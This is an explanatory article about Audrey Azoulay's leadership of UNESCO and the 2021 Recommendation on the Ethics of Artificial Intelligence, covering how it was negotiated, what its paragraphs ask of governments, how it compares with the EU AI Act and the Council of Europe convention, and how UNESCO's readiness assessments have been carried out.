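# Audrey Azoulay and UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence

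## Who is Audrey Azoulay, and how did UNESCO come to adopt a text on AI ethics?

Audrey Azoulay is a French civil servant and politician who led UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, from November 2017 to November 2025. Under her, the agency drafted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a voluntary text that asks governments to protect human rights and dignity as companies and public bodies build and use AI. UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of its Member States, adopted the Recommendation on 23 November 2021. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, and other bodies had already issued principles for AI, but UNESCO's was the first such text that nearly every government had a chance to shape.

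Azoulay, born in 1972, trained at the École nationale d'administration, then the main school for France's senior civil servants, and began her career in the regulation and funding of public broadcasting. She joined the national cinema agency in 2006, advised President François Hollande on culture from 2014, and served as culture minister from February 2016 to May 2017. In October 2017 UNESCO's Executive Board chose her as Director-General over Hamad bin Abdulaziz Al-Kawari of Qatar, by 30 votes to 28 in the fifth round of voting, and the General Conference confirmed her in November. Member States gave her a second four-year term on 9 November 2021, two weeks before they adopted the Recommendation. She left office on 15 November 2025, and Khaled El-Enany of Egypt succeeded her. In June 2026 France's academy of fine arts elected her a member, according to Le 360's *Audrey Azoulay élue à l’Académie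 française des beaux-arts*.

### What a Director-General can do

The Director-General has a staff and a public platform but no vote. *Review of management and administration* (Goitsemang, 2026), a report for the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, describes how UNESCO divides authority. The General Conference approves the programme and budget and adopts UNESCO's standards. An Executive Board of 58 elected Member States meets twice a year to monitor the work. The Director-General heads the Secretariat, which carries out both bodies' decisions. On AI, Azoulay could propose the subject, appoint experts, call meetings and argue in public, and she did all of these, but governments decided whether anything became a UNESCO standard.

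Azoulay's management of UNESCO remains disputed. Goitsemang describes her tenure as a shift towards institutional reform, but found that periodic tensions with the Executive Board had eroded trust in the leadership. Part of the review rests on surveys and confidential interviews, which Goitsemang treats as evidence of perception, not fact. The dispute has continued since her term ended. Africa Intelligence's *Audit of French national Azoulay’s tenure at UNESCO causes unease in Paris* (2026) describes a confrontation between the Qatari chair of the Executive Board and France over a South African audit critical of Azoulay's leadership.

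UNESCO's standards include conventions, declarations and recommendations. A convention, such as the World Heritage Convention of 1972, is a treaty that the General Conference must pass by a two-thirds majority and that binds only the states that ratify it. A declaration states principles meant to inspire governments. A recommendation needs only a simple majority and goes to every member at once as guidance for national law and policy, without being signed or ratified. The AI text is a recommendation, so it could reach all members quickly, but no court or inspector can make any of them follow it.

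### Azoulay's case for a global text

About a year into the job, Azoulay set out her reasons, mostly as questions, in *Towards an Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, an article that the United Nations (2018) published in its magazine, the *UN Chronicle*. She asked how to keep algorithms from infringing privacy, freedom of choice and freedom of conscience, and whether people still act freely when software anticipates and guides their desires. She also asked how to stop programmers from reproducing social stereotypes, especially about gender, whether anyone can program values and who would do it, and who is accountable when a decision is fully automated.

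Businesses, science academies, governments and campaigners were all calling for ethical frameworks for AI, but with too little coordination. Azoulay argued that a global issue needed global thinking, or the world would get what she called a "pick-and-choose" approach to ethics. She thought UNESCO was the natural place for this work because its advisers had reported on the ethics of robotics in 2017, and it had produced declarations on the human genome in 1997 and on bioethics in 2005. She also wanted African countries to take part in developing AI, not only to receive it.

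A single universal code ends picking and choosing only if governments and companies have to follow it, and nothing Azoulay proposed in the article would have required them to. She wrote that the world should regulate AI to conform to fundamental rights, but she proposed only a dialogue that "could eventually lead, with the agreement of Member States" to a set of key principles.

The dialogue began in Morocco on 12 December 2018 with a debate on AI and Africa. Azoulay placed it in Marrakech, but UP' Magazine's *Participants at UNESCO World Conference on Artificial Intelligence call for rights-based governance*, based on a UNESCO press release, places it in Benguérir, a town to the north. UNESCO and the government of Japan organised a larger conference at UNESCO's Paris headquarters on 4 March 2019. Speech Technology's *Participants at Global UNESCO Conference on Artificial Intelligence Urge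 Rights-based Governance* quotes Azoulay as saying there that "the issues raised by artificial intelligence are not technological" but concern "our own humanity". She argued that data records people's choices, so the public has to debate those choices before the systems built on them take effect. According to Digital Watch's *Principles for AI* (2019), she wanted this debate to reach well beyond technical specialists.

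She also announced that COMEST, UNESCO's advisory commission on the ethics of science and technology, had finished a preliminary study of AI and recommended a standard-setting instrument. The study was due before the Executive Board in April. Governments now had a proposal they could act on, whereas three months earlier Azoulay had written of a dialogue that might one day produce principles.

The sharpest doubt at the conference came from Fabrizio Hochschild Drummond, a UN Assistant Secretary-General, who warned that states preferred non-binding agreements because they were drifting from cooperation to competition. "We cannot rely on everyone to be good," he said. No later stage of the work resolved his objection.

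### Two years of drafting

In November 2019 the General Conference asked the Director-General to prepare a recommendation and submit a draft at its next session, two years later. With that resolution, Azoulay's project became the Member States' project. The resolution also settled that the text would be a recommendation, not a treaty.

In March 2020, Azoulay appointed the expert group of 24 independent specialists from all of UNESCO's regions. They worked online because of the pandemic and finished their draft in May, after about six weeks. UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020) carried a notice on its cover that it did not necessarily represent the views of Member States. The experts revised the text after public consultations from June to August, and governments received it in September and had until 31 December to comment.

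Forty-eight Member States, about a quarter of the membership, and two observers replied. UNESCO's Secretariat spent January and February 2021 working the comments into the draft, which by then had four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas. The version that went into negotiations was therefore the work of both the experts and the Secretariat.

UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) gives the fullest account of what came next. Around 300 participants from 102 Member States met online from 26 to 30 April, but got through only a small part of the text. Delegates accepted a proposal by the chair, Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait, to admit only amendments that were important to a country, concerned substance and did not reopen old arguments. After the April session, 130 experts from 70 countries worked through the remaining paragraphs in informal consultations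 over twelve days. They had a little over 40 hours for more than 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs, or roughly eight minutes per amendment. Some paragraphs took hours, so many others must have gone through quickly. The consultations had no power to make decisions, so the closing formal session, held from 21 to 25 June, approved their results paragraph by paragraph. A few states used their right to reopen points.

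Azoulay barely appears in the rapporteur's account of the negotiations, though she had appointed the experts and convened the meeting. The Assistant Director-General for Social and Human Sciences, the post held by Gabriela Ramos, who ran the AI ethics programme, supported delegates throughout. Delegates wanted to cut a list of organisations from the text, but they kept UNESCO's own ethics committees in it after a clarification from the official. The chair of the expert group also assured governments that nobody meant ethics to replace law. UNESCO's press release on the adoption, reprinted in India Education Diary as *UNESCO member states adopt the first ever global agreement*, credits Azoulay with launching the project in 2018 and hundreds of experts with helping to complete it. That division of credit is fair, although it leaves out the diplomats who negotiated the text.

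### What governments fought over

The draft kept a line against giving AI systems legal personality, the standing in law that lets a company own property or be a party to a lawsuit. Several delegations had objected, including Japan, which had paid for the June session, and they asked the rapporteur to record their view. Japan's delegates wanted to leave the question open because it had no international consensus and might matter later, but they did not defend the idea of AI as a legal person.

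Singapore objected to a passage saying that transparency may require sharing code or datasets when serious harm to human rights is foreseeable. It asked who would receive them, and argued that without an answer the requirement could infringe privacy and intellectual property and weaken cybersecurity. This was a good question, but the majority kept the passage without naming a recipient.

Iran and Russia wanted to delete a reference to the precedence of human rights. Russia also wanted to delete the mention of local customs and religious traditions from the same paragraph. The other delegates thought the paragraph balanced social diversity against human rights about as well as possible, and they restored the original. The two countries also tried and failed to tie a passage on open data to domestic legislation. The protection of whistle-blowers stayed in, but the two countries put on record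 that their laws had no such category.

Russia's longest objection was to two tools that UNESCO was to develop: the ethical impact assessment, for examining a particular AI system, and the readiness assessment, for examining a country's laws, institutions and skills. Russia wanted both to be available only on request. It argued that evaluation was not UNESCO's business and that such a long section on it was premature. The Assistant Director-General answered that such practical tools were part of UNESCO's mandate. Other delegates pointed out that they had already added the words "interested Member States", so no government would have to take part. Russia reserved its position, and both tools stayed in the text.

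Elsewhere the text did get softer. In UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, global ethical standards were meant to help in "harmonizing AI-related legal norms across the globe". Some governments replied that nobody had a mandate to harmonise such laws and that variety might be useful. The agreed wording refers instead to "developing AI-related norms", in full respect of international law. Delegates stopped describing access to information and being told about algorithmic processing as rights, but still described privacy as one. They also insisted that human rights law rank above ethical principles. Iran and others pressed for the right to development and got part of what they wanted. The first draft said that dealing with risks should not hamper "innovation", which became "innovation and development" in UNESCO's *Draft Recommendation on the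 Ethics of AI* (2021).

The most consequential change came from Russia, which proposed that states apply the Recommendation "on a voluntary basis". Several delegations thought this was already obvious and accepted it. When discussion moved to the next paragraph, on the duties of business, the majority cited those words as a reason not to weaken the text further. They had already argued against Russia and Iran on open data that the document was non-binding and so did not threaten national law. Voluntary status thus helped the majority keep the firm language. A government that expected courts to enforce the passage on sharing code would probably have fought much harder over it.

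### What "adopted by 193 states" means

Azoulay submitted the draft to the General Conference that autumn, and the conference adopted it on 23 November 2021. Some sources give other dates, because the session closed on the 24th and Azoulay presented the text to journalists on the 25th. The UN News headline, *193 countries adopt first-ever global agreement on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, became the usual description. It is accurate in the narrow sense that the governing assembly of an organisation with 193 members adopted the text. The members did not sign or ratify it, and 91 of them had sent nobody to the talks in April and June.

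Azoulay said the Recommendation gave states "the responsibility to apply it at their level", and that UNESCO would help them and ask for regular reports. She told journalists that many people had thought agreement among 193 states extremely hard, if not impossible, according to Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI*. The membership includes, the same article notes, governments known to use AI for the kind of mass surveillance that the text advises against, and agreeing to it required little of them.

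The United States was not among the 193 member states. It had given notice in October 2017, during the contest that Azoulay won, and it left at the end of 2018. In *The United States Withdraws From UNESCO*, Nauert (2017) cited unpaid dues, the need for reform and "continuing anti-Israel bias" on behalf of the State Department, and asked for observer status. American officials therefore attended the 2021 talks as observers from a non-member state, alongside the Holy See. The United States, home to the leading AI companies, could comment on the text but had no say in adopting it. Israel had also left and has not returned.

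The United States rejoined UNESCO on 10 July 2023, and in July 2025 it announced that it would leave again. The U.S. State Department (2025) said the withdrawal would take effect on 31 December 2026 and that the country would remain a full member until then. The department objected to UNESCO's "divisive social and cultural causes", its attention to the UN's development goals and its admission of Palestine, but did not mention AI. *Here We Go Again* (Cottiero and Haggard, 2025) points out that both Democratic and Republican administrations had opposed the 2011 decision to admit Palestine. When the United States and Israel stopped paying that year, UNESCO lost about 22% of its regular budget. The American share is now 8% of the budget, and Azoulay said that other donors had offset the decline (UN News, *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency*, 2025).

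China remained a member of UNESCO throughout. With the United States gone, it paid the largest membership dues, and Azoulay's deputy, Xing Qu, was a Chinese diplomat. In May 2019 UNESCO and the Chinese government held a conference on AI and education in Beijing. It is hard to tell how much China's influence within UNESCO affected the Recommendation. The rapporteur's account of the disputes does not mention China, but the rapporteur mostly named delegations that had asked to have a concern recorded, and did not identify the sponsors of most of the 300 amendments.

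## What does the Recommendation ask of governments and companies?

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) has 141 numbered paragraphs, which Member States apply "on a voluntary basis". It begins with four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusion, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Ten principles make these more concrete: proportionality, safety and security, fairness, sustainability, privacy, human oversight, transparency, accountability, public awareness of AI, and governance that involves many groups and adapts over time. The longest part sets out what governments should do in eleven policy areas: impact assessment, governance, data, development and international cooperation, the environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication, the economy and labour, and health. Under a short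 part on monitoring, governments check their own progress, with methods and help from UNESCO.

The Recommendation says its values and principles may sometimes conflict. Under paragraph 11, governments weigh them case by case, but any limit on human rights must have a basis in law and be reasonable, necessary and proportionate.

The Recommendation mainly addresses governments, both as users of AI and as lawmakers. Most of what it expects of companies depends on governments, which should adopt policies and make sure that companies follow the principles (paragraph 48). A few paragraphs address companies directly. Companies should have their own procedures for finding and preventing harm to human rights (paragraph 51). Developers in a country with ethical standards for AI should follow those standards when they export to a country without any (paragraph 120).

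### What counts as an AI system

Paragraph 2 of the Recommendation describes AI systems as those that can process data "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour", typically with some reasoning, learning, perception, prediction, planning or control. The Recommendation gives no fixed definition of AI because one would have to change with the technology. This was a sensible choice for a text adopted a year before ChatGPT came out, and the description still fits today's chatbots and agents. The drawback is that it is unclear how simple a system can be and still count as AI. A government program that applies fixed rules to a benefits form makes decisions about people, but its operators could argue that it does not learn and so falls outside the text.

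The Recommendation covers the whole life of an AI system, from research and design through sale, use and maintenance to disassembly. Anyone who takes part in at least one stage is an "AI actor", so a single system can have several, such as the laboratory that trained the model, the firm that sold it and the office that uses it. Paragraph 42 divides responsibility among them according to their roles, but gives no rule for working out each actor's share.

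### The main provisions

Paragraph 26 has the strictest limits. Anyone who wants to use AI should be able to justify both that choice and the particular method, on three conditions:

- The method suits a legitimate aim and is proportionate to it.
- It does not infringe the Recommendation's values and, in particular, does not violate human rights.
- It fits the context and has a rigorous scientific basis.

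Under the Recommendation, a human should make the final determination when a decision is irreversible, hard to reverse or a matter of life and death. The same paragraph of the Recommendation ends with the rule that AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance, the sentence that drew the most press attention. UN News' *193 countries adopt the first global agreement* (2021) reported that the Recommendation "explicitly bans" both uses, but the wording is "should not", and no paragraph defines either practice. The drafters kept the stronger "must" for the condition on human rights.

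Paragraph 27 covers safety and security in two sentences. It says AI actors should avoid and eliminate unwanted harms and vulnerabilities to attack throughout a system's life, with the help of good data and access to it that protects privacy. Paragraph 64 adds that governments and international bodies should develop standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency", but it does not propose any levels.

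Several provisions keep responsibility with people. Under paragraph 35, it should always be possible to attribute ethical and legal responsibility to a person or an existing legal entity. Paragraph 36 lets people hand over control in limited contexts, but they stay accountable, and "as a rule" they should not leave life-and-death decisions to AI. That phrase allows exceptions, but the paragraph lists none. Paragraph 68 rules out legal personality for AI systems, so a company could not escape liability by assigning it to its software.

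Under paragraph 38 of the Recommendation, people should know when AI has informed a decision, have access to the reasons if the decision affects their rights, and be able to put their case to a staff member who can correct the decision. Under paragraph 127, users should be able to tell easily whether they are dealing with a living being or an AI imitating one, and to ask for a human instead. Paragraphs 50 and 51 call for impact assessments, and for broad testing before release of any system that may put human rights at risk.

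The provisions on gender, culture and education are mostly about spending and encouragement. Governments should set aside public money for gender equality in digital policy, use AI to help preserve endangered languages, make local culture easier to find through recommendation algorithms, and teach AI ethics at every level of education. AI in schools should support learning "without reducing cognitive abilities". The section on the environment is stricter. Governments should make sure that developers favour methods that use less data and energy, and paragraph 86 rules out AI where the environmental damage is disproportionate.

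### An example: deciding welfare claims

Suppose a ministry wants an AI system to approve or refuse housing benefit claims by comparing them with past cases. Paragraph 62 of the Recommendation lists welfare among the uses that are sensitive for human rights and calls for independent authorities to monitor the effects.

The ministry would begin with the three conditions in paragraph 26. Paying the right people faster is a legitimate aim. It is harder to judge whether AI is a proportionate way to do it, especially if a simple checklist would work nearly as well. The scientific condition rules out a model that nobody has validated, but it sets no maximum error rate. An official might be pleased with one wrong refusal per hundred claims, but in a country with 100,000 claims a year, that would mean wrongly refusing 1,000 households.

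The ministry must also decide whether a refusal is "difficult to reverse". A tenant who loses a home while waiting for an appeal may never get it back, even if the appeal formally reverses the refusal. The better reading is therefore that paragraph 26 covers such refusals and that an official should make the final decision. The ministry could take the narrower view, however, and nobody at UNESCO could overrule it. The paragraph also does not specify how much work a final human determination involves. An official who confirms 300 refusals a day without opening the files might satisfy the wording but defeat its purpose.

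Paragraph 38 gives clearer answers. The ministry should tell claimants that it uses AI and let them see the reasons for a decision. It should also name a member of staff who can review the case and change the result. A system whose refusals nobody can explain would not meet this standard. But the paragraph sets no deadline for the review and does not settle whether payments continue in the meantime. It also lets governments balance transparency against privacy, safety and security, so the ministry could withhold some details on the grounds that fraudsters would exploit them.

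Under paragraph 43, outsiders should be able to audit the system and trace how it works, and staff who report problems should have protection. The ministry would therefore need to keep records from the first day. Paragraph 43 does not name an auditor. Paragraph 53 adds that an impact assessment should include external review and be open to the public "where appropriate", which leaves the government to decide whether to publish it.

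Paragraphs 50 and 51 call for an assessment before launch of the system's effects on human rights, especially those of marginalised and vulnerable people, and for broad testing before launch, in real conditions if necessary. Neither paragraph sets a minimum standard that the system must meet. Under paragraph 57, the government should prohibit the system's use if the assessment shows that it would violate the state's obligations under human rights law. If the assessment finds lesser harms, such as long delays or a higher error rate for applicants who write poorly, the ministry decides what is acceptable.

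A ministry in the European Union would have to address many of the same questions by law. Under the EU AI Act's *Annex III*, AI is "high-risk" if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The Act's *Recital 58* explains that this is because people who claim benefits typically depend on them and are vulnerable in relation to the authorities. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they deploy such a system. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed the high-risk rules for such uses until 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

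### How it compares with other international texts

The OECD's AI principles date from May 2019 and, like the Recommendation, are voluntary. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, chose a treaty instead. It describes this convention as the first legally binding international treaty on AI and human rights (Council of Europe, 2026).

| | UNESCO Recommendation | OECD AI Principles | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention |
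|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal force** | Voluntary | Voluntary | Binding law across the EU | Binding on states that ratify it, once it is in force |
| **Who it addresses** | Member States first, then everyone involved in AI | Governments, and organisations and people that develop or run AI | Companies and public bodies that supply or use AI in the EU | Governments, which choose how to cover private companies |
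| **Prohibitions** | "Should not" for social scoring and mass surveillance | None | Certain social scoring, manipulation, untargeted collection of face images, sexual deepfakes and other practices, with exceptions | No list; states must consider whether they need bans |
| **Enforcement** | None; states monitor themselves, and UNESCO asks for reports | None; the OECD tracks national policies | Regulators, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover for prohibited practices | National oversight, and reports to a conference of the parties |
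| **Status in December 2026** | Adopted in November 2021 | Adopted in May 2019, revised in May 2024 | Partly in application; main high-risk rules due in December 2027 and August 2028 | Not in force |

Only the EU's law, of the four, carries fines. AlgorithmWatch notes that its prohibitions also cover systems run from outside the EU if their output reaches people inside it. The first prohibitions took effect in February 2025, and the rules for general-purpose AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). A ban on AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes of real people was to follow in December, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

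The convention has not yet taken effect. It needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, and will take effect a little over three months after the fifth, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but not China or Russia. As of late October 2026, only the EU had ratified the convention, so it cannot take effect before February 2027. States also have some choice in how they apply it to private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's main obligations to them directly, while Ukraine will use "other appropriate measures".

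Legally binding rules are usually worded more narrowly, as the treatment of social scoring shows. The EU's ban applies only if several conditions are all met, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The system must rate people over a period of time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and the score must lead to bad treatment in an unrelated setting or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. The EU AI Act does not ban lawful evaluation for a specific purpose. A benefits office could therefore check a claimant's income, but it would probably break the law if it cut housing benefit because an AI score counted the claimant's parking fines.

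The Recommendation's single sentence on surveillance, in paragraph 26, is broader than anything in the EU's AI Act. CIVICUS Lens' *AI governance*, from a global alliance of civil-society groups, points out that the Act allows police some use of live facial recognition and exempts national security. Paragraph 26 has no exemption for police or intelligence services, but there is also no regulator to apply it to them.

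### Did adopting it cost anything?

Governments known for mass surveillance adopted the clause against it, and most of the criticism centred on China. Monitaur's *China backs UN pledge to ban (its own) social scoring* (2021), a summary of a Politico report, described China's support as its first endorsement of an international organisation's principles against mass surveillance with AI. When Gabriela Ramos explained the clause to the press for UNESCO, she called such technologies invasive but named no country or company, according to the South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm*. Such caution is normal in diplomacy, but the clause puts little pressure on anyone if UNESCO will not name a government that ignores it.

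The critics are right that these governments gave up nothing when they adopted the clause. The text does not define social scoring, so China's government can maintain that its social credit system, a loose collection of blacklists and local rating schemes, does not count. Paragraph 141 does at least bar anyone from reading any part of the Recommendation as approval for acts contrary to human rights.

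A binding treaty would not necessarily have done better, since signing one commits a state to little until it ratifies. CIVICUS Lens accused Israel of hypocrisy, saying it had signed the Council of Europe convention while using AI for mass surveillance in Gaza.

Defenders of the Recommendation reply that voluntary norms can shape later law. The drafters hoped for this and wrote in paragraph 69 that norms "can mature into best practices, laws and regulations". The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, which the preamble cites, is one precedent. It was not binding, but governments turned much of it into two binding covenants in 1966. In AI, the EU and the Council of Europe both based their legal definitions of an AI system closely on the OECD's voluntary one.

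The evidence that UNESCO's own text influenced legislation is weaker. The EU cannot have taken its ban on social scoring from the Recommendation, because it had already proposed the ban, as VentureBeat's *AI Weekly UN recommendations point to need for AI ethics guidelines* noted in 2021. UNESCO's drafters also declined to define AI, so lawmakers had no definition to copy from them. The reply is more convincing for countries that had no AI law in 2021 and wanted a starting point.

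## How has UNESCO put the Recommendation into practice?

Since 2021 UNESCO has put most of its effort into helping governments find out what they lack, mainly through readiness assessments, each of which ends in a public report with advice for the country. More than 70 countries had started one by November 2025, when Azoulay left office. UNESCO also developed the ethical impact assessment, advised regulators, wrote guidance for schools and held a series of Global Forums on AI ethics. Several governments have drawn on the Recommendation in national AI strategies. There is much less evidence that public bodies or companies now use AI differently.

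### How a readiness assessment works

Paragraphs 49 and 131 of the Recommendation told UNESCO to develop the method. Its staff did so with more than 20 outside experts and launched it in Prague on 13 December 2022, at the first Global Forum. UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) contains a long questionnaire with five dimensions:

| Dimension | Examples of what assessors look at |
|---|---|
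| **Legal and regulatory** | Whether the country has an AI strategy with a budget, and laws on privacy, public procurement and access to information |
| **Social and cultural** | Inclusion, public trust, health, culture and environmental policy |
| **Scientific and educational** | Research spending, the number of AI researchers, and whether schools teach the ethics of AI along with the technology |
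| **Economic** | The share of job advertisements that ask for AI skills, and plans for retraining workers |
| **Technical and infrastructural** | Internet access in towns and in the countryside, electricity, and the distance to the nearest data centre |

Many of the numbers come from public databases, and UNESCO can fill them in beforehand. Some are crude, such as measuring a country's AI talent by its number of "grandmasters" per head on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. Assessors usually check whether a law or policy exists and then whether anybody has evaluated how well it works. They may skip questions as long as they cover every category.

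An independent consultant or research organisation normally carries out the assessment, with a national team. The outline that UNESCO gives its field offices has roughly six steps, which they can adapt:

1. UNESCO's offices propose a country, or its government asks to take part.
2. UNESCO seeks the backing of senior politicians, so that ministries will cooperate, and brings together a team of officials, academics, campaigners and business people.
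3. At a launch event, UNESCO trains the team and agrees a plan with it.
4. The team collects the answers, and may hold a workshop halfway through to deal with missing data.
5. A wider group discusses the draft report at a final workshop.
6. UNESCO publishes the report on its online observatory, with a roadmap of institutions to build or strengthen.

Outside donors pay for much of this work. UNESCO (2025) told a UN commission that Japan funded projects in 24 countries, the European Commission in 18, and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, in 15. That makes 57 countries if none is counted twice, so UNESCO could not have worked on anything like this scale from its regular budget. Where money is short, one consultant may have to cover several countries.

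### How many countries have finished?

When UNESCO published the method, it planned to support more than 50 countries, according to ITEdgeNews' *UNESCO to support more than 50 countries in designing ethical AI policy*. Some time after May 2024, about 50 countries were using it, 14 of them in Latin America, according to *RAM Methodology*, an article from the regional AI index indicelatam.cl. By November 2025, more than 70 countries were using it, and UNESCO mentioned 28 assessments in Africa.

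These figures include every country that has begun an assessment, and UNESCO gave no separate total for those that had finished. A country can count as having begun after little more than a public event. PMCG's *AI Readiness Assessment in Ukraine* describes one such event, which opened Ukraine's assessment in Kyiv. The countries with finished reports include Chile, Bangladesh, India and El Salvador. Bangladesh's report, UNDP's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report*, came out in November 2025.

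As people repeat the totals, they also tend to overstate what they measure. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) describes the Recommendation itself as "currently being implemented in more than 70 countries", but a government that has only agreed to a study of its laws has not yet implemented anything.

### Chile, the first to finish

UNESCO hired Foresight, a Chilean consultancy, to carry out the assessment with the country's science ministry, and they finished in under a year. A commission of several ministries answered the questionnaire, and 300 people took part in workshops in six regions. UNESCO published the results in a 57-page report, *Chile* (2023).

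The assessors found that Chile's ministries coordinated poorly on the quality and sharing of data. The country had no policy on AI and the environment and little information on how technology affected children, women and sexual minorities. The assessors advised the government to prioritise laws on data protection and cybersecurity, help municipalities write AI strategies, plan retraining for workers and create a specialised body to oversee AI policy.

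In May 2024 Chile's government presented an updated national AI policy and sent an AI bill to Congress. The policy included all the recommendations from UNESCO's assessment, according to indicelatam.cl. Aisén Etcheverry, then science minister, called them "invaluable" for the update, particularly on social and cultural effects, ethical principles and transparency.

The assessment shaped a good part of the policy's content, but it probably didn't prompt the decision to revise it. Chile had had an AI policy since 2021. José Guridi, a co-founder of Foresight, said that the assessment coincided with the update and started discussions in areas that people had overlooked. Guridi's firm carried out the assessment with Etcheverry's ministry as its partner, so neither man is a neutral witness, but their account is modest and plausible.

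The link to the bill is weaker. Etcheverry said the bill used the assessment's findings and followed the Recommendation's ethical principles. But the bill sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are, as the EU AI Act does, and the Recommendation has no such categories, so the bill's structure is probably based more on the Act than on the Recommendation.

UNESCO also lists Chile's cybersecurity law and new cybersecurity agency among the steps that followed the assessment. The assessors recommended the law, but Congress had been considering it since March 2022, nine months before UNESCO launched the assessment method.

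### Findings elsewhere

In Kenya, the assessors found that 17% of people in rural areas had an internet connection, compared with 44% in towns, and that most of the country's nine data centres were in Nairobi. In South Africa, 15% of the population had basic digital skills and 5% had advanced ones, compared with world averages of about 44% and 7.5%. According to Senegal's assessment, AI farming tools trained on data from French-speaking cities worked badly in the countryside and in local languages.

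Most of these findings are about development more than ethics. They matter for the Recommendation because a government without enough specialists will struggle to audit an algorithm or staff an independent regulator. But a ministry could have looked up many of the numbers without UNESCO's help, so the assessments are probably more useful for bringing ministries, researchers and campaigners together to agree on how to respond to the findings.

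Nigeria, Kenya, Ghana and Mauritius drew on the Recommendation for national strategies, according to Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO. UNESCO is reporting on its own influence here, and writing a strategy is easier than passing and enforcing a law. Even so, these strategies are better evidence of influence than the number of assessments.

India's assessment was among the largest. It took 18 months and involved more than 600 people from government, universities, business and civil society, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit*. UNESCO and India's technology ministry presented the report in New Delhi in February 2026. According to the report, India had about 16% of the world's AI talent and more than 86,000 AI-related patents since 2010, but needed stronger legal frameworks, better coordination between national and regional authorities,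 and measures to stop AI from widening social inequality. The ministry is in charge of AI policy, so it was a partner in a report on its own field. This made criticism awkward, though the report still identified gaps in the law.

### Preparedness is not compliance

The main objection to the method is that it measures whether a country is ready to follow the Recommendation, not whether it does so. A government can get credit for a privacy law that its police ignore. El Salvador's assessment, for example, described a strong legal framework that included data protection and cybersecurity laws, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*. Yet the government declared a state of emergency in March 2022 that suspended some rights of people under arrest, and has renewed it many times. Data protection laws are much less useful to people who cannot rely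 on the courts.

Governments also choose whether to take part, so in practice Russia got much of what it had asked for in the negotiations. A government that uses AI for mass surveillance can decline. If it does take part, its own officials supply many of the answers.

UNESCO's defenders can argue that few countries would have volunteered for inspections and that Member States would never have approved them. A country also needs rules before anyone can check whether officials follow them. This is a good answer for a country like Chile in 2023, whose government wanted to know what was missing, but not for governments that disregard the laws and agencies they already have.

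There appears to be no independent evaluation of the AI programme. MOPAN (2025), a network of governments that assesses the international organisations it funds, reviewed UNESCO as a whole. It praised the quality of UNESCO's policy advice but found that the organisation's monitoring needed indicators of outcomes. This criticism fits the AI work well, because the number of countries assessed measures activity and would rise just as fast if every government ignored its report. Goitsemang, reporting for the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, also found that UNESCO had no central system for tracking decisions, which weakened accountability.

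The periodic reports that UNESCO requests from Member States cannot fill the gap, because governments write them about themselves. A second assessment would be more informative. The method allows a government to request one and track its progress on the roadmap, and enough time has passed since Chile's report to make a repeat worthwhile. It would at least show which shortcomings the government had fixed, although it would still not reveal whether a ministry had broken its own rules.

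### The ethical impact assessment

UNESCO's other tool, launched in Prague together with the readiness assessment, comes closer to checking conduct because it deals with one AI system at a time. It is a questionnaire meant especially for public bodies that buy AI. For example, a ministry that wanted software to decide housing benefit claims would describe the system's purpose, consider whether it needed AI at all and work out whom the system might harm. It would then record how it meant to satisfy each of the Recommendation's principles, such as fairness and human oversight.

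Little is known about how much anyone has used the tool. UNESCO was still piloting it in 2023. Two years later, UNESCO described further pilots in the European Commission's 18-country project but did not say how many systems they had examined. National teams also hear about the tool at the final workshop of a readiness assessment and discuss whether to adopt it. This is far from routine use, even though the Recommendation calls on governments to assess systems before launch.

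UNESCO's Business Council for Ethics of AI, co-chaired by Microsoft and the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica, also helps to design and apply the tool. Its members have useful knowledge of how AI products work, but firms that sell AI also have an interest in a test that is easy to pass.

### What companies promised and what they disclose

At the second Global Forum, in Kranj, Slovenia, in February 2024, eight companies and industry bodies signed a commitment to apply the Recommendation. They included Microsoft, Telefónica, Lenovo, Mastercard and Salesforce, but not OpenAI, Google or Meta. The signatories agreed to look for harmful effects of their AI and to prevent or remedy them, in line with national law. They also accepted that companies should test AI systems before release and keep assessing the risks afterwards. Azoulay called on the rest of the industry to follow.

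UNESCO says in its press release on the event, *AI Ethics*, that the agreement "compels" the companies to play their part in protecting human rights. That word is too strong for a voluntary promise. But the parts on testing are more concrete than most corporate statements of principle, and a journalist or investor could reasonably ask a signatory for its test results.

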